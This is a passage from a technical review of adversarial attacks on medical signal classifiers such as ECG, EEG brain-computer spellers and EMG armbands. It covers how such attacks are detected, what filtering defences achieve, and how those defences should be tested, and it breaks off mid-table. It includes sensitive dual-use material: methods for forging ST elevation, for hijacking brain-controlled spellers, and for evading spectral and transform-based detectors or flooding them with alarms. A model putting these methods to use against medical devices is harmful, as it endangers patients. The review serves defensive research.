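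Other researchers have since reused the method. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* applies SAP with the same five kernels, and *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025), a study of children born with heart defects, also smooths its PGD perturbations with Gaussian kernels. Tests based on SAP use noise that is already mostly low-frequency, so they can't show how a low-pass filter would affect ordinary PGD.

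### An ECG attack below 15 Hz

*SCAR* (Semantic Cardiac Adversarial Representation), a preprint by Jia and Liao (2025), includes a PSD of its noise. SCAR computes one universal perturbation for 12-lead ECGs, the standard hospital recording of the heart, taken from twelve angles. At each step, it passes the gradient through a 15 Hz low-pass filter and smooths it over 25 samples, or 50 milliseconds. It then moves the perturbation a fixed distance in the direction of the smoothed gradient and clips any sample that exceeds the amplitude limit. Because SCAR doesn't take the sign of the gradient, it avoids the square edges that PGD produces.

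In the PSD plot, SCAR's noise has its energy below 15 Hz, while an ordinary PGD perturbation extends to high frequencies. Jia and Liao describe the limit as strict, but a little power must get past it because their Butterworth filter rolls off gradually and clipping creates some harmonics. They don't report what share of the PGD noise lies above 15 Hz, so the plot supports the claim that PGD noise has a high-frequency part, but not that most of its power is there.

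The two curves also differ greatly in size. The PGD example stays within 10 microvolts, the usual limit for an attack meant to be invisible. SCAR's limit is 100 microvolts on the limb leads and chest lead V1, and 200 microvolts on the other five chest leads. That is 10 to 20 times the amplitude and 100 to 400 times the power (20 to 26 dB). Jia and Liao chose the larger limit because, they say, heartbeats vary too much between people for a universal perturbation of 10 microvolts to work.

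Noise of 0.1 to 0.2 mV is as tall as a P wave, so a doctor can see it, as Jia and Liao intend. The perturbation raises the ST segment, a classic sign of a heart attack, and 90.2% of the successful attacks produced the label "myocardial infarction", although the optimiser was not set to target it. They suggest that the model relies on the ST segment much as doctors do, so raising it is the easiest way to cause an error.

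It is debatable whether this still counts as adversarial noise. Han and colleagues checked that doctors still gave the altered recording its original diagnosis. Jia and Liao want the alteration to mislead doctors too. They report that cardiologists found the changes plausible, but don't say how many cardiologists or recordings were involved. If a doctor would also diagnose a heart attack from the altered trace, the model has classified the trace correctly and the error is in the forged data. A filter that preserved real ST elevation would also preserve forged ST elevation.

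The preprint's comparison method is more relevant to filtering. Jia and Liao used DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the nearest decision boundary, to compute a universal perturbation with the same allowed amplitudes as SCAR. They applied the 15 Hz filter and the smoothing only after DeepFool had finished. They computed both perturbations on PTB-XL, a public ECG dataset, and tested them on the source model, two other model designs and two other datasets.

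| Target | DeepFool, filtered afterwards | SCAR, filtered at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Source model (a convolutional network) | 80.27% | 82.46% |
| ResNet (a deeper convolutional network) | 16.60% | 58.09% |
| Hybrid of convolutional network and transformer | 34.78% | 30.95% |
| Convolutional network, CPSC2018 data | 25.26% | 29.20% |
| Convolutional network, Chapman-Shaoxing data | 31.12% | 35.38% |

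After filtering removed frequencies well above 15 Hz, the noise still fooled the source model about 80% of the time. A recorder that filtered this heavily would be useless for diagnosis, since Kligfield and colleagues consider even a 1–30 Hz trace too distorted. Designing the attack to account for the filter raised SCAR's success rate on the source model by only 2.19 percentage points.

Amplitude probably explains a good part of this. For a linear classifier, making the noise ten times as large cancels out a filter that lets through only a tenth of its effect. The DeepFool noise had 10 to 20 times the usual amplitude, so it could lose a lot to the filter and still change the label. The preprint doesn't report how often the unfiltered DeepFool noise succeeded or how often a filtered perturbation at 10 microvolts did. Either figure would help separate the effect of frequency from that of amplitude.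 A test that varied the amplitude limit on five chest leads from 0.02 to 0.60 mV suggests that amplitude matters a lot. SCAR's success rate rose steeply to over 90% at 0.2 mV, although the main results give 82.46% for that setting and Jia and Liao don't explain the difference.

Filtered DeepFool noise fooled the ResNet model only 16.60% of the time, but filtering may not be the reason. A perturbation often loses much of its effect when it moves to a different model, with or without a filter. SCAR and the DeepFool method also differ in both how they search for the noise and when they filter it, and either difference could explain the 41-point gap between them on ResNet. On the hybrid model, their order reverses.

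Jia and Liao also report that lowering the cutoff to 5 Hz made the attacked signal visually indistinguishable from the original. They give no success rate for this cutoff, so it is unclear whether an invisible attack can work in the frequency range of the T wave and slow baseline drift.

### Brain-controlled spellers

The most detailed results for EEG come from attacks on spellers, devices that let people type through their EEG. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) attacked two spellers in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*. One relies on the P300, a rise in voltage about 250 to 500 milliseconds after a rare event the person has been waiting for. The user looks at a letter in a six-by-six grid while the rows and columns light up in turn. A classifier judges which row and column produced a P300, and the device types the letter where they cross.

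Zhang and colleagues built the noise by adding up, across the training data, the gradients that would turn a "no P300" response into a "P300" response. They band-pass filtered the sum to 0.1–15 Hz and kept the first 350 milliseconds as a fixed template. The attacker adds this template after the row and the column of the attacker's chosen letter light up. The speller's own filter passes 0.1–40 Hz, which covers the template's band. The 0.1 Hz lower limit is nominal because a 350-millisecond template is too short for a full cycle of any wave below about 3 Hz. Cutting the template off abruptly also spreads a little power beyond 15 Hz.

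With 15 repeats of each flash, the device typed the attacker's letter 95.0% of the time for one subject and 90.7% for the other. The users got their own letter 4.0% and 4.9% of the time, compared with 91% and 93% before the attack. With five repeats, the attacker had fewer chances and succeeded 82.5% and 71.3% of the time. The SNR was about 26 dB for the first subject and 30 dB for the second over the whole trial, and 21 and 26 dB over only the altered periods. The attack also worked on data from eight patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which gradually paralyses people and can leave them dependent on such devices.

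Zhang and colleagues then replaced the gradients with random noise, with the same filtering and energy. Accuracy went from 91% to 92% for the first subject and from 93% to 91% for the second. Since the noise had the same band and power as the attack, the attack's damage came from the shape and timing of its waveform. A defender who found extra power at 0.1–15 Hz in a recording would not know from that alone whether it was harmful.

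The other device is a speller whose 40 characters each flicker at a different frequency, from 8 to 15.8 Hz in steps of 0.2 Hz. It reads the brain's responses to the flicker, which are called steady-state visual evoked potentials (SSVEPs). The speller compares 1.25 seconds of EEG with a set of sine waves for each character, at the character's flicker frequency and its harmonics up to five times that frequency. It then types the character whose sine waves best fit the EEG.

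For each character, Zhang and colleagues searched for a perturbation template that improved the EEG signal's fit to that character's sine waves. They kept the template within the device's 7–90 Hz passband and penalised its energy. The resulting template added a component at the flicker frequency of the character the attacker wanted. In one example, a perturbation changed the output from Y, at 8.6 Hz, to N, at 13.2 Hz. The SNRs were between 24.8 and 26.7 dB. The tests used the eight people, out of 35, for whom the speller worked best. Zhang and colleagues built the templates from one block of each person's data and tested them on five.

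| Subject | Correct before attack | Correct with a random sine wave added | Correct under attack | Attacker's character typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 71% | 44% | 58% |
| 4 | 90% | 68% | 7% | 95% |
| 12 | 90% | 78% | 26% | 75% |
| 22 | 82% | 74% | 11% | 91% |
| 25 | 90% | 84% | 78% | 17% |
| 26 | 90% | 58% | 3% | 100% |
| 32 | 87% | 59% | 3% | 100% |
| 34 | 80% | 48% | 3% | 100% |

Broadband random noise at 25 dB barely changed these scores. A single sine wave of the same power, at a randomly chosen flicker frequency, did far more damage, even though it was made without computing a gradient. Frequency therefore explains much of the attack's effect on the SSVEP speller. The three subjects whose spellers suffered most from the sine wave were also the three for whom the attack always worked, and subject 25's speller was least affected by both. Zhang and colleagues attribute the variation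 to differences between people.

A short timing error by the attacker was enough to spoil the P300 attack, while the SSVEP template tolerated delays fairly well. This fits how the devices work, since a P300 has to follow its flash at the right interval, while the SSVEP template is a steady oscillation with the same frequency whenever it starts.

Zhang and colleagues also plotted average spectra of clean and attacked recordings, and saw no noticeable difference for either speller. A rough calculation suggests why this could happen even with the SSVEP attack, whose noise sits at a known frequency. A 1.25-second recording separates frequencies 0.8 Hz apart, so 7–90 Hz contains about 100 of them. If the clean EEG had equal power at each, every one would hold about 1% of the total. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 dB, the noise has 0.3% of the signal's power, so putting all of it at one frequency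 would raise the power there by about a third. Real EEG is stronger at 8–16 Hz than at most higher frequencies, so the rise would be smaller still.

The plots also average over channels, although the template is much stronger on some electrodes than on others. So a person glancing at an average spectrum would miss the attack, but a statistical test on the right channel and frequency might still detect it.

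### EEG attacks through channels, band powers and public models

An attacker can change how the electrode signals are combined and leave their frequency content almost unchanged. *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces a recording $x$ with $Wx$, where the matrix $W$ turns each channel into a weighted mixture of all the channels. The paper calls $W$ a filter, but it mixes electrodes and has no cutoff frequency. The perturbation is $(W - I)x$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. It is also a mixture of the recorded channels, so it can contain only frequencies already in the recording.

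A low-pass filter cannot remove this attack. If $F$ is the same frequency filter on every channel, then $F(Wx) = W(Fx)$, so filtering the attacked recording gives the same result as attacking the filtered recording. In tests on three datasets, Meng and colleagues brought several kinds of classifier close to chance with one fixed $W$ per model, while a random mixture had little effect. The average spectrograms (plots of power by time and frequency) for an electrode at the top of the head looked almost identical before and after the attack.

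Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbing BEAMs*, took nearly the opposite approach and changed the band powers directly. Brain electrical activity maps (BEAMs) show the power of the delta, theta, alpha and beta bands across the scalp. The attack computes a perturbation of these maps, converts it into changes in the EEG's spectrum and rebuilds the voltage trace. It succeeded up to 80% of the time against models that detect epilepsy from the maps, but at most 1% of the time against models that use the raw EEG.

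Noise against a model that receives only band powers has to alter the spectrum, because the model's input doesn't change unless the band powers do. A raw-EEG model also responds to phase and to the shape of individual waves, so noise against it doesn't have to alter the spectrum. One perturbation can fool both kinds of model, since a modified version of Yu and colleagues' attack reached 80% on the map models and 64% on the raw-EEG models with no extra distortion.

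More recent work attacks foundation models, large networks that developers train on many EEG datasets and release for others to adapt. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) computed FGSM noise on a public model and added it to the inputs of private models adapted from that model. On seizure data, with the least extensive kind of adaptation, the FGSM noise cut the balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of models based on Neuro-GPT from 65% to 7%, while random noise left it at 65%.

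Cong and colleagues plotted the time and frequency content of one successful attack on each of three foundation models, all at an SNR of 20 dB. The EEG kept its main low-frequency pattern in all three cases. The noise against LaBraM looked weak beside the strongest clean components, while the noise against Neuro-GPT and CBraMod covered a broader range. The researchers expected such differences because the models differ in design and sampling rate. The differences also agree with the image studies in which the perturbation's spectrum depended on the model.

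However, one recording per model is weak evidence. The plots also set their power scale to the clean recording's maximum, which in EEG occurs at low frequencies. This makes them hardest to read where the clean signal is weak, which is where noise is most likely to stand out.

Some EEG attacks should leave a much more obvious spectrum. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in physiological computing* describes one in which the attacker adds narrow pulses at regular intervals to some of the training data, so that the same pulses later make the model give a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing. A regular train of pulses has power at every multiple of its repetition rate, and narrower pulses extend that power to higher frequencies. A low-pass filter would at least blunt the pulses but would leave the lowest multiples in place.

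### Which band does the most damage

A more direct way to find the vulnerable frequencies is to confine the same attack to one band at a time and compare the damage. In the 2026 master's thesis *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models*, Tiwari did this for ECG models on the MIT-BIH arrhythmia data and for EEG models on the CHB-MIT seizure data. Tiwari tested ordinary FGSM and PGD attacks, attacks limited to chosen bands, and attacks with learned frequency weights.

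According to the thesis abstract, perturbations at 0–5 Hz reduced performance most for both ECG and EEG. The learned weightings and an analysis of the gradients pointed to similar frequencies. If this holds more widely, the most damaging adversarial noise in these signals is low-frequency, contrary to the usual picture of high-frequency grain. A low-pass filter with any clinically usable cutoff would pass the 0–5 Hz band. A high-pass filter at 5 Hz would remove it, but also much of the T wave in an ECG and the whole delta band in an EEG.

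Protecting 5–20 Hz, where much of the QRS complex lies, made the ECG models significantly more robust. The EEG models stayed highly sensitive to changes in the delta band even under tight limits on the attack's spectrum. The ECG result is slightly puzzling because an attacker kept out of 5–20 Hz could still use 0–5 Hz, the most harmful band. The two ECG findings are compatible if unrestricted attacks gain a good deal from combining these bands, but how the protection worked isn't clear from the abstract.

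The abstract also gives no success rates, perturbation sizes or numbers of models. The sizes matter most because, if the attack could change each band in proportion to its clean power, it could have made much larger changes at low frequencies, and 0–5 Hz might have ranked worst for that reason alone. With equal energy in every band, the same ranking would be much stronger evidence about the models. So far this is one student's result on two datasets, and it needs replication with the energy per band stated.

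*EEG-FM-Audit* (2026) offers some indirect support. It removed one band of about 4 Hz at a time from clean EEG, between 0.1 and 72 Hz, and measured how much worse four models performed. Two were foundation models, Neuro-GPT and LaBraM, and two were ordinary supervised networks. Removing low frequencies caused most of the losses. Since every band had about the same width, filtering itself can't easily explain the pattern.

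A model can depend on a frequency band without being especially easy to attack there. For a linear classifier, deleting a band removes the product of the weights and the clean signal in that band, whereas the effect of a fixed-energy attack depends only on the weights. A model with equal weights at all frequencies would still suffer most from losing the low ones, because EEG has most of its power there. The deletion experiment shows that low frequencies matter to these models, which makes Tiwari's result more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

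### Muscle and pulse signals

Measurements for other body signals are even scarcer. *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks* (Xie, 2025) used radio interference to disturb an armband that recognises hand gestures from electromyography (EMG), a recording of the muscles' electrical activity. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 58.3% at a distance of one metre, but was over 85% at three metres.

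Xie designed the perturbation to occupy 50–150 Hz, where muscle signals are strongest, so the band is a design choice, not a measured spectrum. The armband takes 200 samples per second, so noise between 100 and 150 Hz would alias to 50–100 Hz unless the electronics removed it first. Elsewhere in the preprint, Xie gives the target as 50–100 Hz. Both ranges are far above the 0–5 Hz band that did the most damage in Tiwari's tests. A 40 Hz low-pass filter would weaken this noise but also remove most of the muscle signal that the armband needs.

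Photoplethysmography (PPG), which most smartwatches use, measures the pulse from changes in how skin absorbs or reflects light. *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection* (2021) describes an attack on a model that reads the pulse from video of a face. The attack pushed the model's output towards a sine wave at a different frequency, which gave a false heart rate. The noise was in the video's pixels, so its frequencies don't apply to the one-dimensional signal from a light sensor. A search of preprints found no measured spectrum of adversarial noise for PPG sensors worn on the skin.

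## Tests of detecting attacks from their spectrum

The attacks on EEG spellers did not visibly change average spectra, but a detector might still catch them. It computes a score for each recording and flags those that score too high. The score can come from the recording's spectrum or from how much the model's output changes when the detector slightly alters the recording.

### Alarms based on spectral features

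The simplest spectral detector estimates a recording's PSD and calculates the fraction of total power above a cutoff such as 40 Hz. It flags the recording if this fraction exceeds a threshold. The defender sets the threshold using clean recordings, commonly at the value that only 5% of them exceed.

A more general detector measures the distance from normal spectra. Let $s$ be a list of a recording's log powers in several bands, $\mu$ the average list for clean recordings and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which describes how the bands vary between clean recordings. The distance is

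$$D = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

A change in a normally stable band raises $D$ more than the same change in a band that varies a lot. A defender who has examples of attacks can instead train a classifier on the spectra. Image researchers use the same ideas with a two-dimensional Fourier transform. *DFT-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in MRI Brain Imaging* (2024), for instance, combines Fourier transforms with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it.

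A detector's sensitivity is the share of attacks that trigger an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean recordings that do. Lowering the score threshold for an alarm raises both. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked recording scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

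Natural variation limits what these detectors can do. In the earlier hypothetical ECG, random-sign noise at 25 dB raised the power between 40 and 100 Hz by 76% and a 10 Hz square wave raised it by 19%. Suppose that the clean power in this band varies with a standard deviation of 3 dB between patients, but only 1 dB between recordings of the same patient. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a bell-shaped distribution in decibels, the sensitivity would be:

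| Perturbation at 25 dB | Threshold from other patients (3 dB) | Threshold from the same patient (1 dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sign at each sample | 11% | 94% |
| 10 Hz square wave | 6% | 15% |
| 10 Hz sine wave | 5% | 5% |

The two standard deviations are invented, but the comparison shows why a patient's own earlier recordings could be so valuable. Even with those recordings, no threshold in this band would detect the sine wave or Jia and Liao's ECG perturbation, which has almost no power above 15 Hz.

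### Learned detectors for general time series

The broadest tests use the UCR archive, a public collection of time series from many fields. In *Time series adversarial attacks*, Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network to separate attacked series from an equal number of clean ones, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network was right 62.0% of the time for the basic iterative method (BIM), which is closely related to PGD, and 54.5% for an attack that penalises jumps between neighbouring samples. Pialla and colleagues say a deeper network might do better.

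Their detector read the raw series, but they also ranked the attacks with a smoothness measure that is effectively a spectral feature:

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_t (x_{t-1} - 2x_t + x_{t+1})^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of samples. Apart from small effects at the ends of the series, this sum multiplies the power at each frequency $f$ by $16\sin^4(\pi f/f_s)$. At 500 samples per second, a 100 Hz wave counts about 7,700 times as much as a 10 Hz wave of equal power. BIM produced the least smooth series and was the easiest attack to detect, while the smoothed attack was the hardest. Among the three attacks in between, less smooth series were not consistently easier to detect. One attack produced the second-smoothest series but was the second-easiest to detect, so high-frequency power explains only part of the result.

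A defender often has no examples of attacks to train on. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks In Time-Series Data* (Abdu-Aguye, Makihara and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that needs none. It models only clean series, using measures of complexity and chaos, and treats outliers as attacks. Its accuracy reached 97% on some datasets, but it failed to produce usable features on 13 of the 85.

*Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers* (Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, 2023) improved on this with recurrence plots. A recurrence plot is an image whose brightness at $(t,u)$ is the difference between the samples at times $t$ and $u$. Small perturbations appear as local specks. The method applies one image operation that suppresses the specks and another that enlarges them, then summarises the original and both processed images in six numbers. An outlier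 detector learns the normal range of those numbers. The method worked on all 85 datasets and ranked significantly above the 2020 method against FGSM, BIM, PGD and a fourth attack.

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar say that Fourier methods fail because adversarial perturbations are too small, but they don't include a Fourier detector in their comparisons. The claim is also too broad, since even weak noise can stand out in a band where the clean signal is weaker. Their own detector may raise many false alarms. They set the expected share of outliers in its training data to 10%, so it would probably flag about a tenth of clean series too.

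They also assumed that the attacker didn't know about the detector. An attacker who does know can include the alarm score in the attack and maximise

$$L(f(x+\delta), y) - \lambda\, D(x+\delta)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding the alarm. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) identifies this as a basic weakness of image detectors that rely on a few fixed features, because the attacker can penalise exactly those features. Its proposed remedy is a much richer set of spatial and frequency features, which makes it harder to avoid all of them and still fool the classifier.

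### Comparing outputs before and after a transformation

A transform-and-compare detector runs the model twice, once on the recording $x$ and once on an altered copy $T(x)$. It raises an alarm if the outputs differ by more than a threshold $\tau$:

$$\lVert f(x) - f(T(x)) \rVert > \tau$$

The transformation might be a filter, a little random noise or a change of sampling rate. The method assumes that the model's output stays roughly the same for clean recordings, while an attacked recording often lies just beyond a decision boundary, so a small change can push it back across.

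For a linear classifier, if $T$ is an ideal low-pass filter $P$, the two scores differ by $w\cdot(x - Px)$, which depends only on frequencies above the cutoff. The detector therefore misses noise inside the passband, no matter how much that noise changes the diagnosis. A deep network could still respond differently to in-band noise after filtering, but this is not guaranteed.

Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, tested this kind of detector on two non-physiological datasets: one-second speech commands such as "stop" and "go", and unintended radio emissions from 20 household devices, recorded as voltages. Their attack is a universal perturbation trained with a penalty that discourages any frequency in the attacked signal from exceeding twice its original amplitude. They applied this penalty on a logarithmic scale in the final fifth of training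 so that weak frequencies also counted. They compared the attack with FGSM and an ordinary universal perturbation, both of which had high-frequency components that the clean speech lacked.

For each test, they computed the distance between the model's two outputs on 800 clean and 800 attacked inputs. They used four transformations:

- MP3 compression.
- Quantization, which rounds each sample to an 8-bit value.
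- Down-up sampling, which halves the sampling rate and then restores it.
- Noise flooding, which adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

The table gives the AUC for each combination, averaged over five runs of attack training, with the spread between runs. The values come from the paper's own table because the averages in its text seem to have the two datasets swapped for the ordinary attacks.

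| Data and transformation | Frequency-matched attack | Ordinary universal perturbation | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, MP3 compression | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.92 ± 0.13 | 0.68 ± 0.08 |
| Speech, quantization | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.74 ± 0.18 | 0.73 ± 0.18 |
| Speech, down-up sampling | 0.52 ± 0.01 | 0.89 ± 0.07 | 0.65 ± 0.05 |
| Speech, noise flooding | 0.59 ± 0.05 | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 0.82 ± 0.04 |
| Radio, MP3 compression | 0.56 ± 0.03 | 0.84 ± 0.12 | 0.70 ± 0.14 |
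| Radio, quantization | 0.54 ± 0.02 | 0.80 ± 0.07 | 0.88 ± 0.06 |
| Radio, down-up sampling | 0.54 ± 0.01 | 0.79 ± 0.12 | 0.71 ± 0.12 |
| Radio, noise flooding | 0.58 ± 0.02 | 0.95 ± 0.06 | 0.95 ± 0.05 |

The tests scored 0.52 to 0.60 against the frequency-matched attack, only slightly better than guessing, and 0.65 to 0.95 against the ordinary attacks. Down-up sampling was the least useful test against the frequency-matched attack, or tied for least useful. This fits the linear case. Halving the sampling rate removes the upper half of the spectrum, where the attack puts little power beyond what the clean signal already has.

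Coda and colleagues set all the attacks to the same size, an SNR of 10 dB, but their success rates differed. On speech, the frequency-matched attack changed only about 30–37% of the model's correct predictions. A perturbation that often fails to change the prediction may also do little to make it unstable, which could account for some of the low detection scores. Weak attacks can't explain all of them, because on the radio data the attack succeeded 70–73% of the time and the AUC for detecting it was still no higher than 0.58.

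At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the noise has a tenth of the signal's power. Relative to the signal, that is about 30 times the noise power of a 25 dB attack on an ECG. The transformations would need redesigning for medical signals. MP3 compression discards sounds that people can't hear, which has no obvious equivalent in an ECG. Down-up sampling of a 500 Hz recording would keep everything below about 125 Hz, including nearly all of the smoothed ECG noise that Han and colleagues used.

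None of the three attacks was designed to evade the detector. An attacker could do so by computing $\delta$ so that the model gives the same wrong answer on both $x+\delta$ and $T(x+\delta)$, which would remove the difference between outputs that the detector relies on. The scores therefore probably overstate how well the detector would work if its method were public.

### Detectors for ECG and EEG

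*Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) tested several detectors on attacked EEG recordings, using two datasets and three convolutional networks. The detectors found both white-box and black-box attacks, but white-box attacks were easier to detect, possibly because noise computed on the exact model pushes the model's internal values further from their usual range. That difference is a problem for defenders, because the more realistic attacker is often an outsider without access to the model.

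Other groups have trained networks for the task. *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks for EEG-based Motor Imagery Classification* (Aissa, Lakas and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector for systems that recognise imagined movements. *Adversarial resilience in EEG-based BCI systems* (Ben Aissa, Kerrache and colleagues) later described a single architecture for detection and classification. In *SAFE*, Jia, Chen and Wu (2026) report that Gunawardena and colleagues made brain-computer interfaces more robust to black-box attacks by combining detection with adversarial training. This result doesn't show how much detection alone contributed.

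For ECG, *ECG-ATK-GAN* (2021) cites a detector called ECG-Adv-GAN, which uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. *Detection of Intelligent Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Signals Using Hybrid Machine Learning* (2025) covers a related problem, detecting replaced segments less than a second long in ECGs from 54 people doing seven activities. Its hybrid models averaged over 98% accuracy. The models learn features that are specific to a person and persist across activities, which supports comparing patients with their own earlier recordings. The accuracy may not carry over to adversarial noise, though, because the noise is added to the patient's own heartbeat rather than replacing part of it.

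### Ordinary noise that resembles an attack

Muscle noise is fast and irregular, much like random-sign noise, because many fibres fire at slightly different times. A recording from a shivering patient can therefore look like one altered by an FGSM attack in the 40–100 Hz band of the power spectral density (PSD).

Poor electrode contact can produce spectra similar to those of several attacks. A loose electrode lets in more mains hum, which appears as a narrow peak. When the electrode shifts, the voltage can jump suddenly, which spreads power over many frequencies as the square edges of FGSM do. Slow movement of the electrode adds power at a few hertz or below, which overlaps the band that did the most damage in Tiwari's tests.

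A finer spectrum wouldn't necessarily separate these cases, because a PSD can't show whether a waveform lines up with the model's gradient, as adversarial noise does.

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar tested whether their recurrence features confuse attacks with ordinary noise. They added white noise at 20 dB, the same level as the attacks, and plotted the features for two datasets. The noisy series formed a group separate from both the clean and the attacked ones. They take this as proof that the method can tell noise from an attack. However, their detector flags anything that doesn't look clean, so it would probably flag the noisy series too. To distinguish noise from attacks, it would need a separate category for noise. White noise is also an easier test than muscle noise or a loose electrode, because its spectrum is flat and its strength is constant.

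Real noise in ECGs might cause many false alarms in an attack detector. *Automatic Detection of Atrial Fibrillation from Single-Lead ECG Using Deep Learning* used an autoencoder on the same PhysioNet challenge recordings that Han and colleagues attacked. Noisy recordings make up 3.3% of the set, and the autoencoder's error in reconstructing heartbeats identified them with an AUC of up to 0.91. That error is useful for checking signal quality, but an attack detector that relied on it would also flag noisy recordings. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, a threshold that flags 5% of the other recordings would flag about 60% of the noisy ones.

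Clean recordings can also trigger alarms. *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG* (2026) describes a broad background in both signals that is strongest at low frequencies and varies with arousal, age and disease. A detector calibrated on healthy young volunteers could therefore flag older or sicker patients more often, and they are the ones who most need a correct reading. *FreqPhys* (2026) reports that in pulse measurements from video, slow drift lies mostly outside the pulse's frequency range, but movement also blurs the pulse peak. Ignoring frequencies outside that range would therefore reduce false alarms from drift, but movement would still cause some.

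Xu and Li (2026), in *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks*, argue that a useful detector must distinguish attacks from sensor faults and natural drift as well as from clean data. They also warn that an AUC measured against attackers who don't try to evade the detector can overstate its security.

### How many alarms would be real

Suppose one recording in 10,000 contains an attack, and a detector has 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate. For every 10,000 recordings, it raises on average 0.95 true alarms and $9{,}999 \times 0.05 \approx 500$ false ones, so about one alarm in 530 is a real attack.

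This hypothetical detector is better than any in Coda and colleagues' table. If scores for clean and attacked signals follow bell curves of equal width, 95% sensitivity at a 5% false-alarm rate corresponds to an AUC of 0.99. At the same false-alarm rate, an AUC of 0.95 would give about 75% sensitivity, and an AUC of 0.60 only about 10%.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 clean recordings. A test on 800 clean inputs is too small to demonstrate such a low rate. Even if the detector raised no false alarms in that test, its true rate could be nearly 0.4% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean almost 40 false alarms for every attack.

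The attack rate is invented, and the real rate could be much higher in a setting such as disputed insurance claims. If one recording in 100 were forged, about 16% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, which might justify a closer look at each flagged file. False alarms are a bigger problem in continuous monitoring. A monitor that checks every ten seconds makes 8,640 checks a day, so a 5% false-alarm rate means 432 false alarms per patient per day.

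After an alarm, staff can quickly repeat a short recording. If false alarms on the two recordings were independent, requiring both to trigger the alarm would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.25%, and about one double alarm in 29 would be real. But the false alarms often won't be independent, because a patient with a tremor will probably still have it a minute later. An attacker can also target the alarm. Xu and Li list alert flooding among attackers' possible goals. Flooding a spectral detector wouldn't require a gradient, because ordinary broadband noise would set off the alarm until staff stopped responding.

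## Tests of filtering and denoising as a defence

Unlike a detector, a filter or denoiser changes every recording before it reaches the model. It is meant to remove the adversarial noise while preserving the information needed for diagnosis. An attack that fails after filtering is not enough to show that the defence works.

### What a test has to measure

Let $f$ be the original model, $F_k$ a low-pass filter with cutoff $k$, and $f_k$ a model trained on recordings filtered at that cutoff. A full test measures accuracy in five conditions:

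| Condition | Output to score |
|---|---|
| Clean recording, no filter | $f(x)$ |
| Clean recording, filter | $f_k(F_k x)$ |
| Attack, no filter | $f(x+\delta)$ |
| Filter-unaware attack | $f_k(F_k(x+\delta))$, with $\delta$ computed on $f$ |
| Filter-aware attack | $f_k(F_k(x+\delta_k))$, with $\delta_k$ computed through $F_k$ and $f_k$ |

A test of filtering needs the model's scores on clean recordings, because without them a useless filter can look like a perfect defence. If the filter removed the whole heartbeat, the model would give the same answer for every recording, and no attack could change it. The test also needs several cutoff frequencies, because a cutoff that stops one attack may let another through or remove too much of the ECG.

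Noise computed on $f$ may fail on the retrained model $f_k$ because $f_k$ is a different network, rather than because of the filter. Coda and colleagues' speech attack changed 30–37% of correct predictions on the model it was computed on, but only 15–20% on a second model with the same design and training data, with no filter involved. An experimenter can separate the two effects by also testing the noise on another model trained on unfiltered recordings.

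The filter-aware condition takes the most work to test, and results for other ECG defences show how much measured accuracy can depend on such a condition. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*, Shao, Fu and colleagues (2022) used the 13-layer network and the 2017 PhysioNet data from Han and colleagues' attack. They trained the network with several defences, none of them a filter, and tested each against SAP noise computed in two ways. The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over five trained networks. Clean accuracy was about 86–87% in every case.

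| Defence | Noise computed on the undefended network | Noise computed on the defended network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| Jacobian regularisation (penalises large gradients) | 76.8% | 42.2% |
| Defensive distillation (a second network learns the first one's output probabilities) | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Noise-to-signal regularisation (penalises changes in output after small changes in input) | 83.6% | 73.4% |
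| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 80.4% |

Jacobian regularisation seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy, but it gave no protection once the attacker took it into account. Adversarial training lost only about five points when the attacker adapted to it. All four defences seemed to work reasonably well when the attacker ignored them, so testing a filter only against an attacker who is unaware of it can make the filter look more effective than it is.

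### Results for filters and denoisers

Three time-series studies cover parts of this scheme. Coda and colleagues tried a range of low-pass cutoffs on speech and radio signals. Jia and Liao (2025), who designed the SCAR attack, compared defences for PTB-XL ECGs in their December preprint, *CPR*. Kanthavel and Dhaya (2025) tested two denoisers on EEG in *Breaking the Loop*.

The ECG scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. A perfect model scores 1. The ± figures are standard deviations.

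| Study and data | Defence | Clean score with the defence | Result under attack | Filter-aware attack tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
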